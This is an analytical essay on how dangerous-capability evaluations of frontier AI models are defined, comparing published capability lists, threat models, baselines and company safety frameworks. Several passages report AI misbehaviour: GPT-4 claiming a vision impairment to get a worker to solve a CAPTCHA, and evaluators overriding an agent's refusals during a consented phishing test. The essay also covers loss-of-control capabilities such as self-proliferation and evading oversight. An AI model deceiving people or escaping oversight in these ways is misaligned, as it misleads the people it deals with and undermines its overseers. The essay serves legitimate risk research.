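# What dangerous-capability evaluations should look for: the missing definition and the incomplete lists

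## What an evaluator is asked to find, and the first list of dangerous capabilities

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone make a weapon. The models tested are general-purpose ones like OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, which are trained on large amounts of text and can write, program, plan and answer questions on almost any subject. Developers run these tests on their own models, and outside groups also run them. METR, a research organisation, published a summary of its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026.

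A model's abilities come out of training, and the developer often learns what they are only by trying the model, so a company can end up with a model that is good at cyberattack without having aimed for one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written with guidance from over 100 experts, describes governments as facing an "evidence dilemma": if they act early, they may entrench measures that do not work, and if they wait for conclusive data, the harm may arrive first. A dangerous-capability evaluation is one way to get some evidence early, but the evaluator has to know beforehand what to look for, and there is no agreed definition of which abilities count as dangerous or how strong they must be. Evaluators therefore work from lists of examples. The first appeared in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), which described its own list as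 incomplete.

### From a harm to a decision

An evaluator can't test for danger directly. They start from a feared harm, such as that a model might help an intruder break into a company's network, and work through a threat model, a capability, a test task and a score to a decision about the model. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out most of this chain for computer attacks. A safety case is a structured argument that the risk from a system is acceptable, and engineers in nuclear energy, aviation and railways already use them.

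The evaluator first has to define the harm. The intruder might copy customer records, lock the company's files and demand a ransom, or stop a factory, and somebody must decide which of these matters and how much of it is too much. Goemans and colleagues decline to set a numerical limit because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate risk against one. They also treat the acceptable level of risk as a value judgement that must weigh the model's benefits, and they leave that judgement to others.

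Next comes the threat model, a specific account of who causes the harm, by what steps, and what the AI model contributes. Goemans and colleagues build theirs from an actor, a route to the harm and a target. In their example, a technical non-expert uses the AI model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical national infrastructure. For the company network, the actor could be a teenager, a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service. The choice matters a good deal, because the same AI model may give one actor the last thing it needs and add nothing new for another. Carter Musheno, an intern at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, explains this with a ladder in CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*. Every actor starts with some rungs in place (money, skill, access, staff), and AI can add some of the missing ones.

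Goemans and colleagues suggest that evaluators pick the "easiest" threat models, the ones that need the least sophisticated abilities. They reason that a model that cannot help with these is unlikely to be a serious worry elsewhere. This seems right as long as the order of difficulty is roughly the same for models as for people. But the approach may not cover a model whose mistakes would defeat a beginner but whose suggestions would save an expert weeks. They limit the approach to conventional attacks. For novel attacks, unlike any seen before, they concede that evaluators may be unable to foresee the threat model at all, and they fall back on monitoring after release.

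The evaluator then has to identify a capability from the threat model, meaning the specific ability the AI model would supply. Goemans and colleagues choose two, discovering vulnerabilities and exploiting them. But an intruder may also need to win an employee's trust by email, or to avoid notice once inside, and an evaluator who thinks these are the main obstacles will test for those abilities instead.

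Evaluators won't attack a real company to test a model, so they use a stand-in task. In the template, this is a set of capture-the-flag exercises, in which the solver has to recover a hidden piece of text from a system built with deliberate weaknesses. The evaluator thus replaces the claim that the model is poor at finding vulnerabilities with the claim that it fails these exercises. This assumes that the exercises resemble the real work. Goemans and colleagues want the developer to state that assumption as a separate claim and support it with expert opinion or experiments.

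The score needs a point of comparison. One option is to measure uplift, which is how much better people do at a task with the model than without it. In the template, the model passes if it does not raise an attacker to the next tier of skill, for instance from technical non-expert to "cybersecurity apprentice". Both the tiers and the baseline are choices, since a person without the model still has a search engine and perhaps last year's model. The risk a model adds relative to the chosen baseline is its marginal risk, which shrinks as the baseline gets stronger, even if the model doesn't change.

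The last link is the decision whether to release the model, restrict who may use it, add safeguards, or hold it back. Developers try to commit themselves in advance by setting a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which they (or a law) require extra safeguards. Several companies have published thresholds, and these are not all the same. The score is measured, but every other link is a matter of judgement, so two competent evaluators who judged any one of them differently could reach opposite verdicts on the same model.

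### What a model can do, and what a test can miss

The chain leaves open whether the model would want to help the intruder or would refuse. Evaluators call this inclination propensity, and try to keep it separate from capability. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) show how this works in practice in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*. They were on the Alignment Research Center (ARC) evaluations team, which later became METR. They built four agents by connecting versions of GPT-4 and Claude to software that let the models run commands and browse the web, and gave the agents twelve tasks. One was to obtain a student's university password with a fraudulent email. (The student had consented, and the researchers intercepted the emails.) Because the developers had trained both models to refuse unethical requests, the agent refused ten times in a single run of this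 task, about 6% of its actions. Each time, a human overseer replaced the refusal with a sentence saying roughly that the model would now make a plan, and let it continue. This makes sense for testing what the model could do for someone who had found a way round the refusals, or had stolen the model and retrained it, though it would be an absurd way to measure how the model behaves with ordinary users.

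A model can also fail a test it had the ability to pass. The prompt may be poor, the tools may be clumsy, or the model may need further training to bring out the skill. Elicitation is the effort evaluators make to get a model's best performance, and it has no natural stopping point. Shevlane and colleagues point out that GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to reason step by step significantly raised its performance. Kinniment and colleagues say that their results put no upper limit on the risk from a model, because better software or further training could turn it into a stronger agent. A high score shows that a model has an ability, but a low score shows only that these evaluators did not find it with the effort they made.

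The twelve tasks also show how evaluators can test for a dangerous ability indirectly. The team cared about "autonomous replication and adaptation": whether an AI system could earn money, spend it on computing power, install itself on new machines and improve itself there, and change its approach when a plan failed. Testing all of that would be difficult and possibly unsafe, so they chose tasks they judged to be easier, from searching a computer's files for a password up to the fraudulent email. They reasoned that any system capable of autonomous replication and adaptation could do most or all of these tasks. A warning sign is an easier ability that evaluators treat as evidence that a dangerous one is near or present.

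If replication requires the easy tasks, an agent's failure on them is evidence that it can't replicate, though poor elicitation could also explain the failure. An agent that completes them might still be unable to replicate, because the remaining steps might be too hard. Kinniment and colleagues found that their agents completed only the easiest tasks, and concluded that the agents were far from being able to replicate in the wild. They would not give the same assurance about the next generation of models without further tests during training. The alternative to testing for warning signs is a limit evaluation, the hardest feasible test of the ability. It is so close to the real harm that evaluators should treat a model that passes as having the capability.

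### What testers looked for in GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, after about six months of safety work described in its *GPT-4 System Card*. The company recruited more than 50 outside experts, in fields from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education, to test early versions. It chose the fields partly because earlier language models had shown problems in them and partly because users were increasingly interested in them. It admitted that its way of finding experts probably favoured risks that already concerned academics and AI firms.

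The findings on severe harm were mostly reassuring. Cybersecurity specialists reported that GPT-4 could explain some vulnerabilities in short pieces of code but did poorly at building working attacks on them. For nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical weapons, testers roughly measured uplift by putting the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. They found that GPT-4 in some cases shortened the research by several hours without loss of accuracy. They could not get it to design new biochemical substances, and many of its longer answers were vague or wrong.

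ARC tested whether GPT-4 could replicate itself, in an earlier and smaller round of the work that Kinniment and colleagues later wrote up. It found the model ineffective at copying itself, gathering resources and avoiding shutdown. In the episode that people remember, a hired worker asked the model whether it was a robot, and it claimed to have a vision impairment so that the worker would solve a CAPTCHA for it. But ARC could not train the model further, and it never had access to the version released to the public, which had improved in some of the respects that had limited the earlier ones. OpenAI said that a reliable judgement would need both further training and tests of the released version.

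OpenAI named twelve areas of risk that it had explored. The list includes cybersecurity and weapons, as well as invented facts, biased content, privacy, effects on jobs, and users' tendency to trust the model too much. OpenAI did not claim that this was the best way to divide the subject, and it called the document "not comprehensive". It also did not say which of the twelve were dangerous capabilities in any narrower sense.

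### The nine capabilities of May 2023

Shevlane and colleagues drew that narrower line two months later. The 21 authors came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, ARC and a number of universities and policy institutes. Some of their thinking predates GPT-4's release, since they thank the participants of a one-day workshop on dangerous-capability evaluations held in February 2023. They address "extreme" risk from misuse of a model or from a model that pursues the wrong ends. They give the scale of such risk as tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars of economic or environmental damage, or a comparable disruption of the social and political order. Their examples of disruption are a war between states, a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse, and people and their institutions widely losing power. Deaths and dollars can be counted, at least afterwards,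 but it is much less clear how anyone would establish that public discourse had eroded enough to qualify.

They then list nine capabilities.

| Capability | What it could include |
|---|---|
| Cyber-offence | Finding and exploiting weaknesses in systems, evading detection once inside, slipping subtle bugs into code |
| Deception | Making up believable falsehoods, predicting how a lie will affect someone, passing for a human |
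| Persuasion and manipulation | Shaping people's beliefs, even towards untrue ones, and getting them to do what they otherwise would not |
| Political strategy | The social modelling and planning that an actor needs to gain and use political influence |
| Weapons acquisition | Gaining access to existing weapons or helping to build new ones, for example with usable instructions for a bioweapon |
| Long-horizon planning | Making plans with many dependent steps and adapting them to obstacles, in unfamiliar settings too |
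| AI development | Building new AI systems, adapting existing ones to dangerous tasks, or greatly speeding up people who do so |
| Situational awareness | Telling training, testing and deployment apart, and having information about itself and its surroundings |
| Self-proliferation | Breaking out of its local environment, earning money, buying computing power and running other AI systems on it |

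The text calls the table "non-exhaustive", and the column of descriptions is headed "Could include". The table is therefore a list of examples rather than a closed list. A capability missing from it could still be dangerous, and something missing from the description of cyber-offence could still be cyber-offence. The table also gives almost no levels of capability. It describes a persuasive model as "effective at shaping people's beliefs", which is also true of a decent advertising copywriter. Anyone who wanted a capability threshold would have to supply the number themselves. They couldn't take it from the scale of extreme harm, because that scale measures the harm that results, while the threshold applies to a capability much earlier in the chain leading to it.

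The authors left many generally useful skills off the list, such as browsing the internet and understanding text, while granting that these might matter both to an attacker and to a model evading oversight. The omission is understandable, because a list that included reading would cover every model. But planning over many steps is also a generally useful skill, and it is on the list. The authors do not state a principle for deciding which general skills to include, and they seem to have relied on a sense of which abilities bring a model noticeably closer to harm.

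Two kinds of harm are outside their scope. The first is structural risks, which depend especially on how AI interacts with larger social, political and economic forces. The authors think tests of the model can reveal less about these. The second is harm from incompetence, where a model does an important job badly, which the authors leave to existing tests of accuracy and robustness. This excludes several of OpenAI's twelve areas, since effects on jobs look structural and invented facts are a form of incompetence. The distinction is not entirely clear, because a decline in public discourse counts as an extreme harm on their scale, yet like a structural risk it could easily result from many ordinary uses of AI, without any single capable model causing it.

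The paper comes closest to a definition with a rule of thumb that a model should count as highly dangerous if its profile of capabilities would be sufficient for extreme harm, assuming it is misused or misaligned. The rule considers the whole profile, which matters because the authors expect the worst cases to combine several capabilities, some of which the user, hired workers or other AI systems might provide. Shevlane (2023), in *An early warning system for novel AI risks*, a shorter account for general readers, adds that these capabilities could be used "to threaten security, exert influence, or evade oversight". To apply the rule, an evaluator must already know what is sufficient for extreme harm, which requires a threat model. The authors want evaluations to cover as many plausible threat models as possible, but they list unknown threat models among the limitations of the whole method.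 The later template from Goemans and colleagues has a similar gap. They write that a full safety case needs the claim that the developer has identified all the major domains of risk, but they put that claim outside the scope of their paper and expect developers to rely on third parties, including governments, to support it.

People have continued to propose definitions. More than three years after the list, Musheno proposed that a capability becomes dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". That describes fairly well what an evaluator is looking for. But the evaluator must still decide what is material and which pathways are credible, and the nine examples were a substitute for those same judgements. Why has no definition replaced the list? And what does the lack of one mean for those who write standards for evaluations, and for those who would introduce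 licensing, under which nobody may train or release a model until an authority approves it?

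## Conceptual arguments: why the term resists definition

The term may lack a definition because nobody has worked hard enough on one, but there are also six recurring arguments that the term itself is the problem. A definition might only explain what people mean by a dangerous capability, as Musheno's phrase does, or it might serve as a test evaluators could use to determine whether the term applies to a model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies this higher standard to thresholds for unacceptable risk, asking that several evaluators with the same resources reach the same verdict on the same model. An argument can rule out a shared test of this sort without ruling out an explanation of what the term means.

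### Dual use, and danger as a relation

Dual use is the most familiar of the six arguments. A definition of dangerous capabilities should separate them from harmless ones. But finding a flaw in a program takes the same skill whether one then repairs the flaw or exploits it. When one skill serves both purposes, no description of it, however detailed, will separate the dangerous case from the harmless one.

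The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with phishing in *AI safety is not a model property*. The text of a phishing email might be an ordinary work email that mentions an urgent deadline and asks the reader to open an attachment. The malicious part is in the attachment, which the model that wrote the email didn't have access to, so a developer who wanted the model to refuse phishing would have to make it refuse to write emails. They allow a few exceptions where the output is harmful however it is used, such as sexual images of children. They first included intimate images made without consent, but withdrew this exception after a reader pointed out that a model can't tell whether the person pictured consented.

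The premises seem true to me-too readers of any security textbook, but the conclusion is weaker than it looks.

Evaluators look for abilities that would enable severe harm, but such abilities can also be very useful. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) treats a model with offensive cyber skills in this way, as a hazard that may or may not lead to harm. Showing that a dual-use ability is dangerous therefore does not show that it should be removed. But a list of dual-use skills could grow to include most of what makes a model valuable, unless evaluators limit it by something other than the kind of skill, such as the level of skill or the circumstances of its use.

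A more general argument, probably the most important of the six, is that whether an ability leads to severe harm depends on who uses it, what access they have to the model, and how well the rest of society can defend itself. All of these can change while the model stays the same, so the danger isn't a property of the model, and no list of the model's properties will capture it. Suppose a model can find flaws in hospital software. This is alarming if hospitals take six months to install fixes and much less so if they take a day, but the model's test score is the same in both cases.

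Narayanan and Kapoor make the argument about biological weapons. They write that information on making pathogens is already on the internet, and that the hard parts are obtaining materials, keeping cultures alive without infecting oneself, and spreading the result. This is partly a factual claim about what models can add, which needs checking again as models improve, but whether a capability is dangerous will still depend on circumstances. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025) point out in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* that engineers traditionally judge a system in its context of use (for a self-driving car, the road layout, speed limits and weather), whereas work on frontier AI usually looks at the model before it has any particular context. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop with 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, and conclude that capabilities are sources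 of risk rather than risks in themselves.

Still, many useful terms are relational. Whether a substance is poisonous depends on the body that takes it, so toxicologists specify the species, route and dose. An evaluator can likewise use a threat model to specify the actor, access and defences. The argument therefore rules out definitions that mention only the model, but not those that also mention these conditions, although such definitions will need revising whenever the conditions change.

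O'Keefe gives a more practical reply in *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, which says that some safety measures belong at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or its setting. One could accept this claim about where to intervene and still agree that danger is relational. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), on giving cyber defenders privileged access to AI, comes closer to a working compromise. It grants that the real risk depends on factors such as the cost of adopting the model and the resources of attackers and defenders, but because these are so hard to assess, it recommends using the model's level of capability as a proxy. This proxy works as long as the factors it omits stay roughly constant. It overstates the danger if defenders improve, and understates it if someone builds an easy interface that lets amateurs run attacks.

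Narayanan and Kapoor also want testing to continue. They want testers to give early warning when a model can automate a whole attack, from gathering personal details to hiding the traces. To do that, testers need some idea of which abilities to look for.

### Harmless skills in combination

One argument is that some harms require several abilities, each harmless alone, so classifying abilities one at a time as dangerous or harmless will miss those harms. Summarising the news accurately, writing in the voice of a local resident, translating, and keeping many conversations going at once are together a good part of what a disinformation campaign needs, but an evaluator would probably pass each one on its own. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading information increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false information did. A propagandist could get accurate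 summaries from a model that never produces false statements and add the misleading context by hand.

Defining dangerous combinations of capabilities instead would be hard because there are so many. Shevlane and colleagues' nine capabilities alone give 36 pairs, and 502 combinations of two or more (2⁹ = 512, minus the nine single capabilities and the empty set). Everyday skills like summarising would add many more. Evaluators would also need to consider combinations of models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) notes that people could use two models with slightly different abilities together in more harmful ways than either one alone.

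In practice the problem is probably smaller than the arithmetic suggests, because abilities tend to rise together. Jackson and colleagues give the example that a model good at creating malware is likely to be good at avoiding detection too. If so, a few tests can stand in for many combinations. An evaluator can also avoid listing combinations by testing a complete task from beginning to end, since the model will need whatever combination of abilities the task requires. Shevlane and colleagues' rule of thumb allows for this, because it applies to the model's whole profile. I think the argument from combinations is a good reason not to judge abilities singly, but not an obstacle to a definition that refers to profiles or complete tasks.

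### Dangerous compared with what?

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, sets capability thresholds relative to existing tools, which now include many AI models. The argument from baselines begins with this kind of comparison. Calling a model dangerous means that it adds to the risk, but added risk has to be measured against a baseline, and several baselines are defensible. The same model can count as dangerous under one baseline and not under another, so the result depends partly on which baseline is chosen, and no test of the model can settle that choice.

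Williams and colleagues list four baselines in use or under discussion: human performance on the task, the state of the world at an earlier date, the company's own previous model, and a competitor's model. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, reduce the choice to two. A pre-AI baseline is a world without modern AI systems, such as one with only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the riskiest models already available. They reviewed developers' safety policies and found that the policies were inconsistent about which baseline they meant. They worry most about a shift towards post-AI baselines, under which each new model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

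An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose that the yearly chance of a certain kind of attack was 1% before modern AI, that each new model adds 0.6 percentage points, and that developers tolerate any increase below one point. Every model passes if they compare it with the one before, but the second model fails if they compare it with the world before modern AI, because the total increase has reached 1.2 points. After ten models the yearly chance is 7%, and developers who used the moving baseline have recorded no failures.

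A competitor's model is an even more awkward baseline. Thirteen organisations had published safety frameworks by October 2025, and Williams and colleagues found that at least six referred, explicitly or implicitly, to risk relative to competitors. Anthropic and OpenAI argued that if a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, a company that relaxes its own adds little to the total risk. This is sensible up to a point, but the company has to know what its rival's model can do and which safeguards it has, and some harms, such as bad health advice, grow with the number of people using weakly protected models. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler and colleagues, 2024) adds that if companies also count the models they expect from competitors, each could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Meta's framework of February 2025 reserved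 its highest level for cases where the harm would not occur without "this particular model". Taken literally, that would allow two companies to release equally dangerous models in the same week without either reaching the threshold.

An exchange under the forum post *Marginal risk is BS* is about how small one developer's share of the total risk can look. Suppose that each of three developers is independently 80% likely to cause a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. Without one of the developers, it is still 1 − 0.2², or 96%. Each developer can therefore truthfully claim to add only 3.2 percentage points, which is about a thirty-first of the total rather than the third one might expect.

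Evaluators still need baselines, because without one a library would count as dangerous. Narayanan, Kapoor and their colleagues developed a framework for assessing marginal risk and used it to find that openly released models added little risk in automated vulnerability detection but a substantial amount in the making of non-consensual intimate images. Koessler and colleagues think marginal risk suits harms that AI makes worse, like cyberattacks, but not harms that AI would create, like a system acting outside human control. They also want increases expressed in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths means far more deaths than a 5% rise in shark deaths.

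A fixed pre-AI baseline prevents the drift, but it gets harder to use. As Jackson and colleagues point out, attackers are building AI into their work in ways that outsiders can't easily see, so data on what attackers achieve without it will become scarcer. Evaluators may have to recruit people and have some work without AI. A definition can still meet this argument's requirement if it names a dated baseline and its authors defend the choice.

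### Unforeseen routes and disputed losses

Engineers in nuclear power and aerospace can usually say in advance how their systems might fail. Jackson and colleagues think this doesn't hold for general-purpose AI, because a model with open-ended abilities, used in open-ended settings, can contribute to harm in ways that nobody can fully list. If they are right, a definition that lists dangerous abilities will be incomplete by an unknown amount. The workshop participants saw the same problem in estimates of risk. Analysts model only the scenarios they have thought of, so their totals may be lower bounds. Even in a well-studied field like cybersecurity, there is no objective way to tell whether they have considered enough scenarios.

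But a definition doesn't have to list its instances. Doctors had a workable idea of infectious disease long before they had identified most of the organisms responsible. Musheno's phrase about weakening a constraint on a pathway to harm would cover a pathway that someone discovers next year, though an evaluator can't design a test for it this year. So the argument rules out any closed list that claims to be complete, however well it is drafted. It doesn't rule out an open definition, but that definition will include things that nobody knows how to test for.

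The last of the six arguments is about the word "severe". People decide which losses are severe partly by what they value, and measurement alone can't settle what they should value, so no purely technical definition is possible. Shevlane and colleagues' scale starts at tens of thousands of deaths, while SB 53, a Californian law that Jackson and colleagues discuss, refers to events causing more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Neither threshold is a factual mistake. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, accepts that deciding which catastrophes justify costly precautions involves value judgements, and therefore wants public input. The argument shows that evaluators can't find the answer in their data and that someone with the standing to decide must do so, as legislatures do when they set a speed limit.

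Some critics think the existing choices leave out too much. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* that criteria centred on capabilities suit some risks badly, such as risks to fundamental rights. A hiring tool that rejects qualified applicants from one ethnic group does a lot of harm if thousands of firms use it. But a test of what the model can do won't reveal this harm, because any model that can rank applicants can rank them unfairly. Evaluators would have to look at how the model actually behaves and where firms use it.

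One complaint is that the severity threshold is so high that only mass death and economic disaster meet it. The threshold can be lowered, and according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* a minority of company frameworks already cover unlawful discrimination at scale and child sexual exploitation. The other complaint is that capability is the wrong thing to measure for such harms, which changing the threshold would not fix. Dangerous-capability evaluations therefore seem unable to assess these harms, and other tests must do so. Excluding these harms becomes a serious problem if a regulator treats a model that passes the evaluations as safe in general. Ziosi and colleagues also report doubts about whether harms to rights can be expressed in terms of risk management at all.

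### One capability, worded three ways

Most of these difficulties recur when someone tries to write a definition. The example definitions below are invented, and all concern deception.

| Wording | What it covers | What evaluators could agree on |
|---|---|---|
| The model can deceive people. | Scams, bluffing in a game, white lies, hiding its aims from the people who oversee it | Very little, since almost any model that writes fluently qualifies |
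| The model can keep up a false identity in a long conversation, well enough to get money or access from a stranger. | Many kinds of fraud, but not a model that misleads its own developer | Clear cases, with disputes over "long" and "well enough" |
| Posing as a bank in a text chat of 20 messages, the model gets a security code from at least 30 of 100 volunteers. | This one trick, in one medium, with these people | Nearly everything |

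The broad wording leaves nothing out, so no result could count against it. The narrow wording gives a verdict that two teams could reproduce, but it doesn't cover fraud by telephone or fraud that takes months. A model trained never to imitate a bank could fail the task and still be very good at other deceptions. A model could also pass without being much of a threat if banks had stopped using such codes. The middle wording is the most attractive, but it has some of both defects.

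Real thresholds vary in the same way. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) sets out companies' wordings for cyberattack thresholds. Google DeepMind refers to "sufficient uplift" for high-impact attacks. Magic, a smaller developer, includes a case where the model makes it at least ten times cheaper for an expert attacker to find previously unknown flaws in software. Magic's wording gives a number, but to test it an evaluator would first have to establish what finding such a flaw costs without the model.

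Evaluators can use both kinds of wording by stating the concern broadly and treating narrow tests as evidence for it. Karnofsky suggests something like this when he pairs each threshold with a limit evaluation, which makes the broad wording more definite. Evaluators can then design tests that are easier to run and that a model would have to pass before it could pass the limit evaluation. I think this is the best available arrangement.

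It doesn't remove the trade-off, because somebody still has to judge whether the narrow tests represent the broad concern, and judge again when models or defences change.

### How the United States lists dangerous pathogens

Biosecurity officials had to regulate a relational hazard long before AI developers did, and they used lists. The danger of a bacterium depends on who has it, how good the laboratory is and whether people have immunity or treatment. US law nevertheless requires the government to keep a list of "select agents and toxins", and it controls who may possess, use or transfer them. CDC's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2024) says the health department's part of the list covers agents that could pose a severe threat to public health and safety. This criterion is as vague as anything in the AI literature, but a laboratory only has to check whether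 an organism is on the list, not judge whether it meets the criterion.

The law also requires officials to review and republish the list every two years (Federal Register, 2024). In the round that ended in December 2024, the agriculture department published a proposal in January, invited comments and issued a final rule alongside the health department's. Five agents came off the list on 16 January 2025: three species of *Brucella* bacteria, African horse sickness virus and a plant pathogen. APHIS (2024), the agriculture department's inspection service, expected the change to let more laboratories do safe research that would help control these diseases. A list that is too long therefore also does harm by limiting useful research, and this review procedure could correct such a list.

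A list of organisms doesn't cover what a scientist does with them. In 2004 a National Research Council committee under the geneticist Gerald Fink named seven kinds of experiment that deserved review, including those that would make a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen more transmissible. In a workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues call the resulting framework the most technically mature attempt to use thresholds to govern capabilities that could enable mass harm. The US government's 2012 policy on such research combined two closed lists. It covered an experiment only if the experiment used one of 15 named agents, none of which was a coronavirus, and could be expected to have one of seven effects.

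Later policies widened the scope, and in July 2026 the White House replaced them with one that bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, describes this as a change from a limited list of pathogens to an approach based on the research's possible consequences. But the new policy still contains a list, which now covers only effects instead of both organisms and effects. Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explains that the policy defines the research by seven outcomes, including greater transmissibility, resistance to treatment and the reconstruction of an extinct agent.

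The government has given up some testability for breadth. Work on an unlisted virus is now covered, but somebody has to predict whether an experiment will make the virus more transmissible, and two reviewers may well disagree. The policy therefore adds review and reporting, including independent assessments of some projects, as NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) describes. It is too early to know how well this works.

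The precedent shows that regulators can use lists for relational hazards. It offers less support for listing AI capabilities, though, because the pathogen list names things that a laboratory can identify, and deception in a model can't be found by sequencing. Lists of AI capabilities are more like the list of outcomes, so they will also need reviewers. The new policy doesn't include such a list for AI in biology. According to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026), it sets up a group of officials to monitor the field.

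### Whether it is enough to guess and revise

AI companies published their first thresholds without explaining how they chose them, and Karnofsky doesn't blame them. He argues that because companies are already building more powerful models without a consensus on the risks, they shouldn't wait for one before committing to safeguards. Thorough research on every threshold could take years, during which the models would improve and prevention might become harder. He would rather have developers make an educated guess, design tests around it, and refine both as they learn. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also expects thresholds to change with regular reassessment, because society is adapting to AI.

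This is hard to fault as advice to a company, but it assumes that companies will go ahead regardless. An authority with the power to license models could make them wait. The choice would then be between a guess now and a better rule later, without a race in the meantime.

Karnofsky also explains that a threshold's vagueness matters little while a model fails easy tests, because the model is then below the threshold on almost any reading. Once the model passes them, the verdict depends on how the threshold is read. Anthropic was in roughly this position with Claude Opus 4 in 2025. Williams and colleagues recount that the company released the model with stronger protections while it was still trying to determine whether the model had passed the threshold that required them.

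Revisions also need to be checked. The list of pathogens is revised on a legal timetable with a period for public comment, whereas a company can revise a voluntary framework when it likes. The catastrophes that the thresholds are meant to prevent have not happened, so, as Jackson and colleagues observe in their workshop paper, nobody can check the underlying estimates against outcomes. If each revision also treats the models already on the market as normal, the thresholds will drift as Alaga and Chen describe. Guessing and revising is a good way to decide what to test next year, but a weaker basis for a rule that binds people who disagree with the guess.

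None of the six arguments rules out every definition. The arguments from dual use, relations, combinations and baselines rule out definitions that mention only single abilities of the model. The argument from values rules out definitions that evaluators could apply by measurement alone. Only the argument from unforeseen routes sets a limit that more detail can't remove, because a definition broad enough to include those routes can't come with a complete set of tests.

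Conceptual arguments can't show how much this matters in practice. That requires examining the lists, the tests and the models. An incomplete list might miss one route to severe harm or many. Evaluators might nearly always agree, even when a threshold is vague enough to allow disagreement. If abilities do rise together, even a crude list could be enough to catch most dangerous models, including some that are dangerous for reasons its authors never considered.

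## Published lists compared

Companies were not obliged to use the nine capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues listed in 2023, but they have committed to the lists in their own safety policies. These policies name the abilities the companies watch for and the safeguards they will add when a model has them. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. If people who work on AI risk shared an unwritten understanding of dangerous capabilities, these policies should name much the same abilities and keep naming them from one version to the next.

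### What five developers track

Anthropic lists its categories in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July 2026, and OpenAI lists its own in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). The categories for Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI can be found in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which covers twelve companies' policies as they stood in December 2025. In the table, "loss of control" means that an AI system sabotages, deceives or escapes the people in charge of it.

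| Category | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yes, two thresholds | Tracked | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No | Under research | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cyberattack | No | Tracked | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Automated AI research | Yes | Tracked | Yes | No | No |
| Manipulation | No | Left to other policies | Yes | No | No |
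| Loss of control | Yes | Under research | Yes, as exploratory | No | Yes |

Biological and chemical weapons are the only category that all five developers cover. Every developer except Anthropic also has a cyberattack category.

The lists differ on nuclear weapons, even though a nuclear explosion is severe by anyone's standard. Anthropic's policy of May 2025 covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons together, but its current thresholds mention only chemical and biological weapons. OpenAI treats nuclear and radiological weapons as a subject for research, while DeepMind and xAI keep them on their lists. The developers presumably disagree about how much a model could contribute when the main obstacle is getting the material, which is a question about the threat model and not about the capability.

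Of the twelve policies in METR's comparison, eleven mention biological weapons, and ten or eleven mention cyberattack, depending on whether Cohere's concern about malware counts. METR names automated AI research as the third of the most common threat models, but only six policies include it. Two policies, DeepMind's and NVIDIA's, include manipulation. NVIDIA's and Cohere's also include unlawful discrimination, though capability tests are badly suited to finding that sort of harm.

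Companies have taken up the nine capabilities listed in 2023 unevenly. Cyber-offence, weapons and AI development are now standard categories. OpenAI is still researching self-proliferation, long-range planning and some forms of deception. None of the twelve policies has a separate category for political strategy. Nobody seems to have argued that including it in the 2023 list was a mistake, and the companies may have left it out simply because they found it hard to test.

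Some companies word their lists as provisional. G42, a company based in Abu Dhabi, calls its two capabilities "an initial list", and Magic refers to "at least four" threat models. But companies usually have to add safeguards only when a model reaches a threshold, and they set thresholds only for the categories they have chosen. OpenAI, for instance, has thresholds for its three tracked categories but not for those under research. Even a list worded as provisional therefore works as a closed list until the company revises it.

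### The same category in different words

The best evidence that developers agree in practice is their thresholds for biological weapons. Anthropic's lower threshold covers a model that can significantly help people with "basic technical backgrounds", such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain a weapon and deploy it. OpenAI's "High" level covers a model that can meaningfully help a novice with basic relevant training to create a known threat. Microsoft's "High" level includes a model that meaningfully improves what a person with a scientific or technical education could do with a known weapon. All three companies describe nearly the same person, someone with some scientific training but no experience of weapons.

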